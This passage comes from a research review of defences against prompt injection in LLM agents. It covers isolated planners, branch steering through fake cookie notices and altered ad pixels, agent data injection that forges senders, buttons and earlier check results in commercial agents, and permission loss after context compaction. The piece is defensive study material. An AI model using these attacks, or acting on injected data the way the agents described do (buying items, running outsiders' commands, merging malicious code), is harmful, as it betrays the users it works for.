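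Progent scored low even though it can revise its rules as it works. Li and colleagues found that its rule writer had trouble identifying which tools a task needed when there were many to choose from. The errors built up over a long task until the rules blocked almost every useful tool. With GPT-4o, the agent completed none of the 20 shopping tasks, which offer 39 tools. Across the 12 models, Progent's overall completion rate ranged from 1.7% to 28.3%, and its attack success rate reached 13.6% with Qwen3-235B.

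DRIFT did best among the designs that restrict what the agent may do. It writes a plan and a set of constraints from the user's request, then has a model judge whether to allow departures from the plan as the agent works. Three of the researchers behind AgentDyn also developed DRIFT. With GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT completed 18.3% of the tasks, half ROPE's rate with the same model in a test by ROPE's developers. ROPE checks arguments and leaves the order of steps open, which may let the agent complete more tasks than checking steps would when the steps are hard to predict.

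Li and colleagues see trained models such as Meta SecAlign as the most practical option, because it kept its completion rate and let through only 9% of attacks. But they tested it with a fixed attack, and it did far worse against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. The training must also have changed more than the model's resistance to injections, since the underlying Llama model completed only 10% of the tasks.

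Newer models with no defence look better than most entries in the table. GPT-5-mini completed 65.0% of tasks with an attack success rate of 0.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% with a rate of 0.9%. Li and colleagues think developers probably trained these models on well-known attack texts like this one. Their handwritten attacks for the AgentDyn settings succeeded in 2.1% of cases against GPT-5-mini, 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1. They concede that their attacks are weak against the latest models, and describe AgentDyn as mainly a test of how much useful work a defence allows.

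The completion rates also depend on an instruction given to the agents. They kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. In a real product, asking the user might be the right response to an unexpected demand for a code, and it could let the stricter designs complete some of the tasks they failed.

### Planning before the agent sees the screen

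In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues tried fixed plans on computer-use tasks, which seem especially unsuited to them. A computer-use agent operates ordinary programs through the screen. It takes a screenshot, clicks or types, and repeats until it has finished. The same click can log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. An isolated planner never sees the screen, so it has to write a single program that covers whatever might appear.

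The researchers adapted CaMeL for this and had the planner follow a routine of observing, verifying and acting. Suppose a user wants to browse a database of natural products on a medicines website. A much shortened version of the plan might be:

```
screen = describe_screen("Is a website open, or only the desktop?")

if matches(screen, "A website is open") == "OK":
    if matches(page_elements(), "A cookie notice is visible") == "OK":
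        click(find("the button that accepts cookies"))
    click(find("the site's own search box"))
    type("natural products")
elif matches(screen, "Only the desktop is showing") == "OK":
    click(find("the browser icon"))
    ...
```

`describe_screen` and `find` run quarantined models on the screenshot. The function here called `matches` gives another quarantined model a description and a prediction, and the model returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter uses the result to choose a branch.

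This takes very long programs. Foerster and colleagues compared the plans with those that CaMeL writes for AgentDojo:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use, ordinary instructions | Computer use, with the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

Roughly half the steps in the longest plans are fallbacks that do not execute in a given run. About 24 of the 40 branches depend on what a quarantined model reported, compared with about two of the four in an AgentDojo plan. Whoever controls part of the screen can therefore try to influence many more decisions, but only between branches the planner wrote.

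The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. On one set of 60 tasks, the agent with ordinary planning instructions completed 11 within three attempts, and the agent with the new routine completed 35. The improvement came from general advice in the planner's instructions, such as how to handle cookie notices, what to do when a click has no effect, and when to stay on a website rather than search elsewhere. Foerster and colleagues say writing this advice took about as much engineering as building an earlier kind of computer-use agent. The advice does not weaken the isolation, because it is the same whatever is on the screen.

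The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of model that looked at the screen. The agent completed 39, 40 or 41 of the 60 tasks within five attempts, depending on which of three models looked at the screen. Among nine planners compared on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12, Grok-4 ten and the weakest two four each. GPT-5 completed only three on its first attempt, fewer than Grok-4, but gained more than any other planner from later attempts. Several other planners wrote almost the same plan every time, so extra attempts rarely helped them.

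The guarantee is narrower here than in CaMeL's original setting. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to, so Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies. Text on the screen still cannot add a step to the program, but it may cause a planned click to land on the wrong button.

### Five attempts, selected tasks and the cost in tokens

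Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure is the share of tasks the isolated agent completed within five attempts (62 of 109), using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look at the screen. With one attempt at each task, it completed 31, or 28.4%.

The 109 tasks are those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation, in one attempt of at most 15 steps, so its score on this set is 100% by definition. This biases the comparison against the isolated agent, because Claude would probably fail some of the tasks if it tried again, and the set excludes any task that only the isolated agent could do. The extra attempts strongly favour the isolated agent. When each agent gets one attempt, the isolated agent scores 28.4%, about half the headline figure.

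The 15-step limit also kept longer tasks out of the set. With that limit, Claude scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark, compared with the published 58.1% for runs of up to 50 steps. Nobody has measured how much of that higher score the isolated design would keep.

The claim of a 19% improvement for small models has a similar basis. The isolated agent with UI-TARS, a small open model, scored 29.0% on the whole benchmark, and UI-TARS alone scored 24.4%. The isolated agent was allowed three attempts at each task and UI-TARS alone only one, and both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld cannot check automatically and that were counted as successes. On the other 339 tasks, with one attempt each, the isolated agent completed 51 and UI-TARS alone completed 60. The isolated agent also used a much larger model as its planner.

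Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that repeated attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. They also point out that the planner could write several plans at once, since no plan depends on an earlier failure. A benchmark can restore the computer to its starting state after each attempt, but on a user's own computer, a failed attempt may already have changed a file or submitted a form.

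The researchers also built a version based on FIDES, whose planner chooses one step at a time, and compared the two on the set of 60 tasks. They measured tokens on 17 tasks, with five attempts for the isolated agents:

| Version | Completed in one attempt | Completed within five attempts | Tokens, relative to the unprotected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on CaMeL | 25 of 60 | 39 of 60 | 1.88 times |
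| Based on FIDES | 20 of 60 | 40 of 60 | 29.6 times |

The FIDES version is so expensive because it resends the whole history to the planner at every step, while the CaMeL version calls the planner once for each plan. The CaMeL version's price increased by more than the ratio of 1.88 suggests, because it produced about 35 times as many output tokens as the unprotected agent, and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. The 17 tasks cost $5.40 with the CaMeL version and $76.07 with the FIDES version. Both totals exclude UI-TARS, which ran on the researchers' own machines.

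Choosing one step at a time also required a looser rule about what the planner may learn. The FIDES version lets the planner see the answers to yes-or-no questions about hidden values. Enough questions about one value could reveal all of it, so the researchers limited each run to 70 calls and each value to five uses.

Foerster and colleagues conclude that computer tasks depend less on what appears on the screen than researchers had assumed. Their results support this for tasks that an ordinary agent could finish in 15 steps, and many of those tasks begin with the same few routines. The results do not contradict AgentDyn's result for CaMeL. Foerster and colleagues also say that an isolated planner cannot handle a task whose steps appear only in untrusted text.

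### Letting outside text influence the plan again

In their March 2026 position paper, Xiang and colleagues propose letting the agent revise its plan. Suppose a user asks for last week's sales figures from a billing service, and the service replies that it has retired the address in the agent's plan. A useful agent would look up the new address and continue. A branch in the plan could cover this one problem, but they think nobody can list every problem in advance, especially when debugging.

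The agent's permissions may have to change as well. When a service crashes only in live use, the evidence may be in a log file that the developer did not mention. The log then determines which other files the agent needs to open. Rules written at the start would either forbid those files or allow far too many.

Revising a plan in this way lets an outsider's text influence it, and code cannot always tell a good revision from a bad one. Code can check whether a new web address is well formed, but not whether it belongs to the user's task. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a model has to make some security decisions. They would show that model only a structured record of the steps so far and the proposed change, without the page or email that prompted the change, and let it decide only whether the change fits the task.

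They make two proposals that divide the work between models and code. In the first, a model states which instructions it intends to follow before it acts on them. Code then searches for the same words in the trusted and untrusted parts of the input to find where each instruction came from. The developer can block every instruction from the untrusted parts, ask the user about each one, or have a model predict beforehand whether a source ought to contain instructions. For example, a library's "get started" page should contain instructions, but a customer review should not.

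In the second proposal, a model writes a small checking program for each result. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the revenue column of the right table and discard the text around it.

These proposals reduce the outsider's influence but don't remove it. A hostile page that recommends a malicious package still puts the package's name into the proposed change, and the judge may approve it because installing a package fits the task. Matching words also works only if the model repeats its instructions faithfully. An attacker might get it to follow an instruction that it never states, and Xiang and colleagues mention attacks on this step as a concern. They accept that using a model in this role rules out a complete guarantee. They aim to make low-effort attacks fail and successful ones take a lot of effort, which they compare to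 the protection a sensible human assistant provides. The paper reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence of how much effort a successful attack would take.

Xiang and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on a model trained to ignore injections. If a document contains an attack, the agent should probably treat the rest of it as unreliable too. When the model skips the hostile sentence and carries on, the program gets no warning that anything was wrong.

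They would leave some decisions to people. A bug report may tell the agent to download and run a script that reproduces the fault. Running the script is relevant to the task, but it may also give an attacker control of the computer, just as it might if a human programmer ran it. Even a perfect model could not know whether this developer permits running the script.

### Returning only the fields the agent asked for

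In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that replans freely but reads much less outside text. The main agent runs in an ordinary loop. With each tool call, it specifies which fields to return, such as a list of names and email addresses. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and fills in those fields, and the main agent receives only the fields.

A worker may need other tools to find an answer. If it proposes a call that could change something, a separate model, the validator, checks the call first. The validator receives the user's request and a list of earlier calls, but no tool results. If it rejects the call, another model strips the raw result of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

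Wen and colleagues wanted to prevent an injection from staying in the context window for the rest of a task, where it can affect every later decision. They tested an unprotected agent on AgentDojo. In tasks with four tool calls, injections succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived with the first result, 15.4% when they arrived with the second, and never when they arrived with the last.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, they found:

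| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 63.4% | 47.0% | 7.2% |
| DRIFT | 58.5% | 47.9% | 1.3% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentSys, workers only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.2% |

The last row shows the system without the validator or the model that removes instructions. Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping raw results away from the main agent. The two extra models lower the attack success rate further and help the agent finish more tasks, because a worker can recover after a refusal. On ASB, another set of attacks, 4.25% of attacks succeeded against the full system.

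The protection is incomplete. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that text fields can carry an attacker's words. If the calendar assistant worked this way, the main agent might ask for the titles and times of today's entries, and it would then read any instruction the stranger had written as the title of the invitation. The validator checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, and does not enforce the declared fields. It does not check the main agent's own calls either, so if the title persuades the main agent to search for the contracts, nothing in the design stops the search.

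Jacob and colleagues closed this gap in their bug-fixing agent by allowing only numbers and choices from fixed lists to pass, and the agent fixed far fewer bugs. AgentSys can receive a name or a file path, but this leaves a small risk. Wen and colleagues report that AgentSys also resisted adaptive attacks, but no independent group has tested it the way Nasr and colleagues tested the trained defences and detectors.

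The AgentDojo scores are also poor evidence of how well AgentSys replans, since only six of the tasks require replanning. AgentDyn would be a better test. Several researchers worked on both AgentDyn and AgentSys, and one of them, Chaowei Xiao of Johns Hopkins University, also co-wrote the position paper, so the benchmark, the design and the argument for replanning do not come from independent groups.

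CaMeL's 30% is well below its earlier AgentDojo results with other models, so such comparisons depend heavily on which model does the planning. A small model that performs well one step at a time may write poor programs.

### The case for keeping the planner isolated

An attacker can try to manipulate the planner through any text that returns to it. Even a judge model that sees only a proposed change is reading words an attacker may have chosen. Limiting the judge's input should make it harder to fool, but nobody yet knows by how much. The protection from an isolated planner doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is.

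Foerster and colleagues point out that isolation also makes serious harm depend on what the user has asked for. An attacker can redirect a payment only if the user's plan already includes one. The attacker must also deceive the quarantined model at least twice, about the recipient and about the confirmation button, and the two answers have to agree. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something private and sends something out. An agent that replans can acquire those steps during any task, even one that began as a request to look up a train time.

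Isolation also lets a company use an outside vendor's model as the planner without showing it the screen, and run the model that looks at the screen on its own machines. As planners improve, the agent should complete more tasks while the guarantee stays the same. A developer who relies instead on a model's resistance to injections has to retest that resistance with every new model.

Isolation can leave tasks unfinished, but users usually notice an unfinished task more easily than a hijacked agent. If an assistant cannot pay a bill, the user can pay it by hand, but the user may never find out that the assistant has sent contracts to a stranger. This argument for isolation is weaker for long tasks, because an agent that stops at the sixth of ten steps may leave an order half placed. People would also soon stop using an agent that completes none of AgentDyn's tasks, and isolation would then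 no longer protect them.

The planner can sometimes replan without giving up isolation, because some outside data can be trusted. If the billing service belongs to the user's own company, the developer can label its replies as trusted and let the planner read them, as FIDES allows. If it belongs to someone else, the program can still pass the planner an error code from a fixed list. The code could show that the old address is gone, but the planner would still need a trusted source for the new one.

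John's email is harder. If the mail system can confirm that John sent it and the user trusts him, the planner can read the email and write a plan from it, but the user's safety depends on John's account being secure. If the sender is a stranger, the user has asked the agent to let an outsider choose its steps. Any rule that keeps outsiders from choosing steps would block that request, so the only protection left is to limit what those steps may do.

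## 2026: Attacks that change the facts and leave the sequence of steps alone

An isolated planner keeps outsiders from adding steps, but the steps it plans still have to use what outsiders write. Suppose the user asks the calendar assistant to send the boss today's schedule or, if the budget meeting is off, to tell him that the user will work from home. The planner writes:

```
1  events = read_calendar(today)
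2  off = quarantined_model("Is the budget meeting off?", events, yes_or_no)
3  if off:
4      send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body="No meeting, so I'm at home today.")
5  else:
6      text = quarantined_model("Format this as a schedule", events)
7      send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=text)
```

If the stranger titles the invitation "Budget meeting moved to three", the model in line 6 may put the wrong time in the schedule. If the title is "Budget meeting cancelled", the model in line 2 may answer yes, and the user misses the meeting with the boss. Either way, the program runs only the lines the planner wrote, and the email goes to the right person. Neither title contains an instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in data does not help.

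Foerster and colleagues therefore distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Isolating the planner provides control-flow integrity. Data-flow security would also stop untrusted text from manipulating the values passed to the planned calls and the answers that conditions depend on.

### Branch steering

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated branch steering on their own computer-use agent. In this attack, someone who controls part of a web page deceives the model that reads the screen, and the model's false answer makes the program take a branch that suits the attacker. They assume that the attacker knows the task and can roughly predict the plan.

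Plans for browsing usually include a routine for dismissing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice in an advertisement. The agent clicked it and landed on a page the attacker controlled. The planner could not tie the routine to a particular page because it gets no information about which page is open when a step runs.

In a second attack, the researchers altered the pixels of an advertisement on a medicines website. The plan was to use the natural products database, but the model chose a link to one drug and gave the plausible reason that the drug was a natural product. An advertiser could use this attack to draw agents to its products. It took more work than the fake notice because the researchers needed access to the internals of the model, which was a small open one.

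They tried two cross-checks. In the first, another model compares the proposed click with the page's underlying list of elements, which often labels advertisements. This check flagged the simpler fake notice in 6 of 10 runs. The second adds a further model that compares the answer with the screenshot. It flagged a more advanced version of the notice, which had replaced the advertisement's identifying mark, in 5 of 10 runs, but neither check detected the altered pixels.

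The checks also raised false alarms. Over five attempts at each of 17 harmless tasks, the first check wrongly flagged four tasks and the second three. On web pages, every false alarm concerned a genuine cookie notice, even though the researchers had already told the checking models to look only for fakes in advertisements. A broader check would have to treat as suspect more of the ordinary buttons and notices that an agent must click to complete its tasks, and Foerster and colleagues found that such a check prevented a significant amount of legitimate work. The agent used 6.57 times as many tokens as an unprotected one with both checks, and 1.88 times as many without them.

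One false answer is enough to redirect the agent or make its task fail, though not to redirect a payment.

### Forged senders, buttons and records

Agents without a fixed plan have the same weakness. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft describe a form of it that affects products already on sale. A tool result mixes fields the service fills in, such as an email's sender, with fields an outsider writes, such as its body. Punctuation separates the two. An attacker can write a body that imitates the start of another record, and the model may then report a second, nonexistent email from someone the user trusts.

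A parser, the code that splits structured data into its fields, would treat the imitation as part of the body. A model relies on resemblance, so even punctuation that no parser would accept can mislead it.

Let *M* be the model, *I* its instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which arrives inside *U*. In ordinary prompt injection, the model behaves as if *A* were part of its instructions:

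*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*).

In agent data injection, it behaves as if *A* were part of the trusted data:

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*).

Three of the same researchers had already distinguished prompt injection from data injection in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025). The new paper shows what the second kind can do:

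| Products | False fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity, Nanobrowser | Which button an identifier refers to | The agent clicked "Buy Now" while trying to read more reviews |
| Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI | Who wrote a comment on a project | The agent ran an outsider's command as a maintainer's fix |
| The same three coding agents | What an earlier check returned | The agent merged malicious code that it had never read |
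| ChatGPT and Claude, connected to email | Who sent a message | The assistant named the wrong sender |

OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted the button attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Choi told The Hacker News in July that his team knew of no shipped or planned fix. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

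Choi and colleagues first gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool result and asked simple questions about it. In the calendar cases, the attacker controlled only an event's title and used it to try to change the event's apparent start time or identifier. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases across all the structured records, which included emails and project comments, and in 33.3% to 100% of cases on web pages.

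They then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against agents that used GPT-5.2:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, a detector that reads tool results | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck, a model that reviews the agent's actions | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT, a plan-then-execute design | 40.7% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
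| CaMeL with policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode, which also tracks implicit flows | 0.0% |

AgentDojo's ordinary injections succeeded against the same undefended agent only 0.2% of the time. The gap between that figure and 49.1% probably overstates progress in defending against ordinary injection, because AgentDojo's attacks are old and unchanging. The 49.1% success rate also includes some false final answers as well as harmful actions.

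CaMeL's 23.1% came partly from a bug in its interpreter, which dropped the untrusted label when a quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result. Without the label, the policies did not restrict how the value was used.

### What strict parsing would have prevented

In every attack in the products table, some ordinary program already held the correct fact. The mail service knew the sender, the browser knew which element each identifier referred to, and the agent's own software knew which tools it had run. The errors arose when a model worked those facts out again from text. Code could have supplied them directly, but it could not have answered the related questions in the last column:

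| Fact | Where code can get it | What parsing leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An email's sender | The sender field | Whether the sender is telling the truth |
| A button's identity | The browser's own record of the page | Whether a notice on the page is what it claims to be |
| A comment's author | The author field | Whether the maintainer's fix is safe |
| A completed check | The program's log of tool calls | Whether the code that was checked is harmful |
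| A meeting's time | The start field of the user's own entry | Whether a stranger's "moved to three" is true |

This works only if the program uses the parsed field. CaMeL without policies kept untrusted results in variables, but a quarantined model still extracted values from them, and a quarter of the attacks succeeded. Code must also parse the original record. The web agents gave their model a plain-text summary of the page that did not distinguish a real entry from an imitation in a review, so a parser reading that summary would have made the same mistake.

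Random tags on field names help the model recognise real fields. With the tags, the agent completed 83.3% of tasks, compared with 86.5% without them. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list that the model processed as a whole, such as a fake transaction in a history it was adding up. Code that summed the parsed amounts would have ignored the extra item.

Stripping punctuation from untrusted fields is a worse defense than parsing them. It nearly eliminated the attack on structured records, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths, and the share of ordinary questions the models answered correctly fell from over 80% to around 70%.

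Parsing would not have protected the user from the two false titles in the calendar. A parser would correctly extract the fact that a stranger created an entry called "Budget meeting cancelled", but its output would not show whether the stranger was an impostor or the organiser's new assistant. The program could accept only the organiser's entries, but it would then miss a real cancellation that arrived any other way.

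### Permissions after an agent's history is condensed

An agent can also lose a correct record of who wrote what while it is working. When a long session nears the limit of the context window, many agents have a model summarize the earlier turns and continue from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) studies how this affects systems such as Progent, which derive an agent's permissions from the user's request.

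In all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded, Claude Code and Codex put the summary of the conversation where the user's latest message normally goes. A permission system that reads the request from that position therefore treats a model's summary of the user's messages, the documents and any injected text as the user's own words.

In the clearest test, the user first gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from an attacker and states a different account number as plain data. The session is long enough to trigger a summary, and the user then asks the agent to pay this month's rent. When GPT-4o wrote the rules from the summary, Progent allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When GPT-5.5 wrote them, Progent allowed it in 59% of cases. When either model wrote the rules from the user's own messages,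 Progent never allowed the payment. In another test, an agent working under the rules from the summary completed the transfer in 33 of 80 runs.

Claude Code and Codex do not use Progent, so these results do not measure how often either product would pay an attacker. Fei and colleagues also changed Progent to write new rules for each request. With this change, an agent completed the second task in 41 of 60 sessions, compared with 7 of 60 when the rules were fixed at the first request.

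The models that wrote the summaries were good at spotting commands. Two recent OpenAI models flagged the injected instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number or address. They rarely flagged an account number that appeared as ordinary data, and Fei and colleagues prove a limit that helps to explain this. Let *p*ₗ be the probability that a system allows a payment to the account in a notice when a legitimate source wrote the notice, and *p*ₐ the probability when an attacker did. If the system sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it, then

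*p*ₗ − *p*ₐ ≤ TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between everything the system reads in the two cases. If TV is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine notices, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the forgery is a perfect imitation, TV is zero and the system accepts both equally often. Unlike a false account number, an injected command usually has no legitimate counterpart to hide behind.

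The remedy keeps two versions of the history. The agent reads the summary, while the permission system receives only the user's messages, word for word and in order. Each message carries a cryptographic tag that lets code detect whether any are forged, missing or reordered. If any are, the system blocks all tool calls. When the agent read the summary in 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, seven of the attacker's actions succeeded without this permission system and none with it. The agent completed 13 or 19 tasks with the permission system, depending on where the program put the summary, and 27 when it read the full history.

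OpenAI made a related change to Codex in October 2026. The model that reviews Codex's actions now treats a summary as the assistant's words. When Fei and colleagues rewrote a stored summary to include a false request from the user, the earlier version approved 5 of 33 payments and the new one approved none.

CaMeL depends less on the summary because it attaches permissions to individual values, but 3 of 36 attacks still succeeded against it after condensing. The gate is also limited when the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives. The user's exact words then allow any account listed in the notice, so the system again has to know who wrote the notice.

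### Restricting answers and destinations

Jacob and colleagues restrict a quarantined model to returning numbers, yes-or-no answers and fixed choices. These cannot carry a new command, but they can be wrong. In line 2 of the calendar program, a single yes or no decides whether the user attends the meeting. A wrong date moves an appointment. In the "Buy Now" attack, the harmful value was the number of a button.

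The restriction protects more when code builds the list from trusted values. If the quarantined model can choose a recipient only from the user's contacts, the stranger might get the schedule sent to the wrong colleague but cannot supply an outside address. Hu and colleagues describe a drawback in realistic tasks, where the quarantined model has to reduce a large amount of text, much of it irrelevant, to a few permitted values without knowing exactly what the other model needs for its next decision.

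A policy on where values may go can block a payment to an account number from an untrusted notice, however convincing the notice is. CaMeL's strict mode stopped all 108 data injections this way, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks. With Progent, the agent completed 81.4% of them, but Progent let through more than a fifth of the attacks because its rules did not always restrict the argument the attacker had changed.

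### What a person sees before approving

Claude in Chrome asked for permission before the harmful click. Its dialog named the website but not the button or the reason for clicking it, so users saw the same message whether the click would make the purchase or open a review. Claude Code's dialog for merging the malicious code showed the number of the proposed change but nothing about its contents.

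More explanation doesn't help if it comes from the deceived model. Before running the outsider's command, Claude Code displayed it and described it as the maintainer's suggestion. A careful user who had asked for the maintainer's fix would have had good reason to approve it. AlignmentCheck had a similar problem. It referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person, but it identified the injected data as the cause in only one and gave unrelated reasons for the other 13.

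A useful dialog would take its facts from records that code can parse. It could show the button's real label, the account that posted the comment, or the checks the agent had actually run. For the rent, it could show that the payment would go to an account listed in the notice and that the user had earlier given a different one. The user would then know what to question, but would still have to call the landlord to find out whether the landlord had really changed banks.

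## 2024 to 2026: How much of a product builders put in code

In most products that use a language model, code chooses some steps and the model chooses others. In its December 2024 post, Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they give predictable results, and agents for products that need flexibility and decisions by a model at scale. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

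The post describes five kinds of workflow:

- Prompt chaining runs model calls in a fixed order, and code can check the result after each one.
- Routing has a model classify the input, which then goes to the path prepared for that class.
- Parallelisation runs several model calls at once, and code combines the answers.
- An orchestrator model breaks the task into subtasks and gives them to worker models.
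- An evaluator model criticises another model's draft, and the two repeat this in a loop.

The orchestrator chooses the subtasks after reading the input. If an outsider wrote part of that input, they can influence which subtasks run. A product can therefore count as a workflow under Anthropic's definition and still lack control-flow integrity.

Commercial tools also mix model control and code control. In Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control*, every request starts at the same topic, where a model usually chooses the next topic. Within a topic, the developer can write if/else conditions that code evaluates.

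### Reliability and security as separate reasons

Dex (2025), of the software company HumanLayer, advises developers in *12 Factor Agents* to "own your control flow". He found that most products sold as AI agents were ordinary code with a few model calls in well-chosen places. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, the advice came from conversations with more than 100 founders, builders and engineers.

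Owning the control flow means writing the loop yourself, so that code can handle each request from the model differently. If the request is for a list of software versions, the program fetches the list and continues. If the request is to release a new version, the program waits for a person to approve it. HumanLayer's own deployment tool works this way. Code installs the new version on a test system and runs the tests. A small agent then handles the release and any comments from staff, such as a request to release another component first. Code then runs the tests again.

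Dex's reason is reliability. He reports that agent loops tend to get lost after 10 to 20 turns, and he would limit each agent to between three and ten steps, or 20 at most. A simple formula in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) shows why length matters. If a task needs *n* steps and step *k* succeeds with probability *ρ*ₖ, the whole sequence succeeds with probability

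*R* = *ρ*₁ × *ρ*₂ × … × *ρ*ₙ.

With 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, *R* is 36%. The formula applies equally to a workflow with 20 model calls, so fixing the order of the steps does not raise *R* by itself. If code does 15 of the 20 steps without error, *R* rises to 77%. The formula assumes that nothing recovers from a mistake, but Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, counts recovery from errors among the strengths of agents.

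Suh made a similar case in *Agents Need Control Flow, Not More Prompts* (May 2026), a short essay that programmers discussed at length. He argues that a developer who starts writing "MANDATORY" or "DO NOT SKIP" in a prompt has reached the limit of what prompts can do. He wants code to define the stages of a task and check the result of each. Without such checks, somebody has to watch the agent as it works, inspect all its output afterwards, or trust it unchecked.

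Neither Dex nor Suh discusses prompt injection. *Use code for control flow, agents for reasoning*, a note on a personal website, lists security separately from reliability. The two need different evidence because reliability depends on how often a system fails on its normal inputs, while security depends on what an attacker can achieve by choosing the input. A step that fails on one message in 10,000 is very reliable, but an attacker will look for that message and send it repeatedly.

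Some measures serve only one of the two purposes. Checking that a model's answer has the right format catches many accidental errors, but a deliberately false answer in the right format still passes. Dex also suggests adding error messages to the model's context so that it can correct itself. This helps with accidental failures, but an error message may quote the text that caused it, which an outsider may have written. His pause between the model's choice of a tool and the tool's execution serves both purposes, because systems such as Progent check their rules at that point.

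### What fixed steps gained and lost in tests

The best-known early evidence for fixed steps comes from bug fixing. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a program with three phases. In the first, a model reads the bug report and a list of the project's files, and narrows the search from files to functions to lines. In the second, it writes several possible repairs. In the third, it writes tests that reproduce the bug, and code runs these along with the project's existing tests to choose a repair. Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite (32%) at an average cost of $0.70. No open-source agent had done better at the time.

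Xia and colleagues blamed the agents' poor results on the models of 2024, which misused tools, explored aimlessly and could not recognise misleading information. Better models may have fewer of these problems. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that Agentless cannot revise a repair that fails the tests. Anthropic now lists coding as one of the two most promising uses of agents, because test results show the agent whether its change worked. The ordinary agent in Jacob and colleagues' later experiment fixed about two-thirds of its bugs, though it was tested on a different set.

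The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Agentless to show that a fixed pipeline repairs bugs better than an agent that plans for itself. The Agentless result dates from 2024 and cannot support that claim about current agents. But the design is still in use, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tests its models on software tasks with a simplified version of it.

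Agentless would still need to run its tests in a sandbox when given a stranger's bug report, even though its steps follow a fixed order. A model writes those tests after reading the report, so hostile text in the report could lead to harmful code in a test.

Two later studies compared fixed workflows with agent loops on a range of tasks. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, used 19 benchmarks and one model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, a study from Alibaba, used Claude Sonnet 4 for the results below:

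| Task | Study | Fixed workflow | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 benchmarks | Kumar and colleagues | 64% | 56% |
| Calculations from financial reports | Kumar and colleagues | 75% | 32% |
| Maths problems about tables | Kumar and colleagues | 90% | 97% |
| Retail customer service | Kumar and colleagues | 52% | 56% |
| Planning a trip | Qiu and colleagues | 35.6% | 10.4% |
| Science experiments in a text simulation | Qiu and colleagues | 56.7% | 43.3% |
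| Household tasks in a simulation | Qiu and colleagues | 97.0% | 91.0% |

Kumar and colleagues' workflows cost an average of $0.70 per 100 tasks, compared with $1.66 for the loops. The loops did better on seven of the 19 benchmarks, mostly by small margins. Workflows don't always cost less, though. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026), a workflow that divided the work among several agents wrote correct programs in 59.3% of runs, compared with 33.3% for a single agent, but used 66% more tokens.

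The comparison in the table favours the workflows because Kumar and colleagues spent about six weeks building and tuning them, while the loops received the same tools and a default prompt. The eight-point difference therefore reflects what the programmers had learned about each task, as well as any benefit from putting the order of steps in code.

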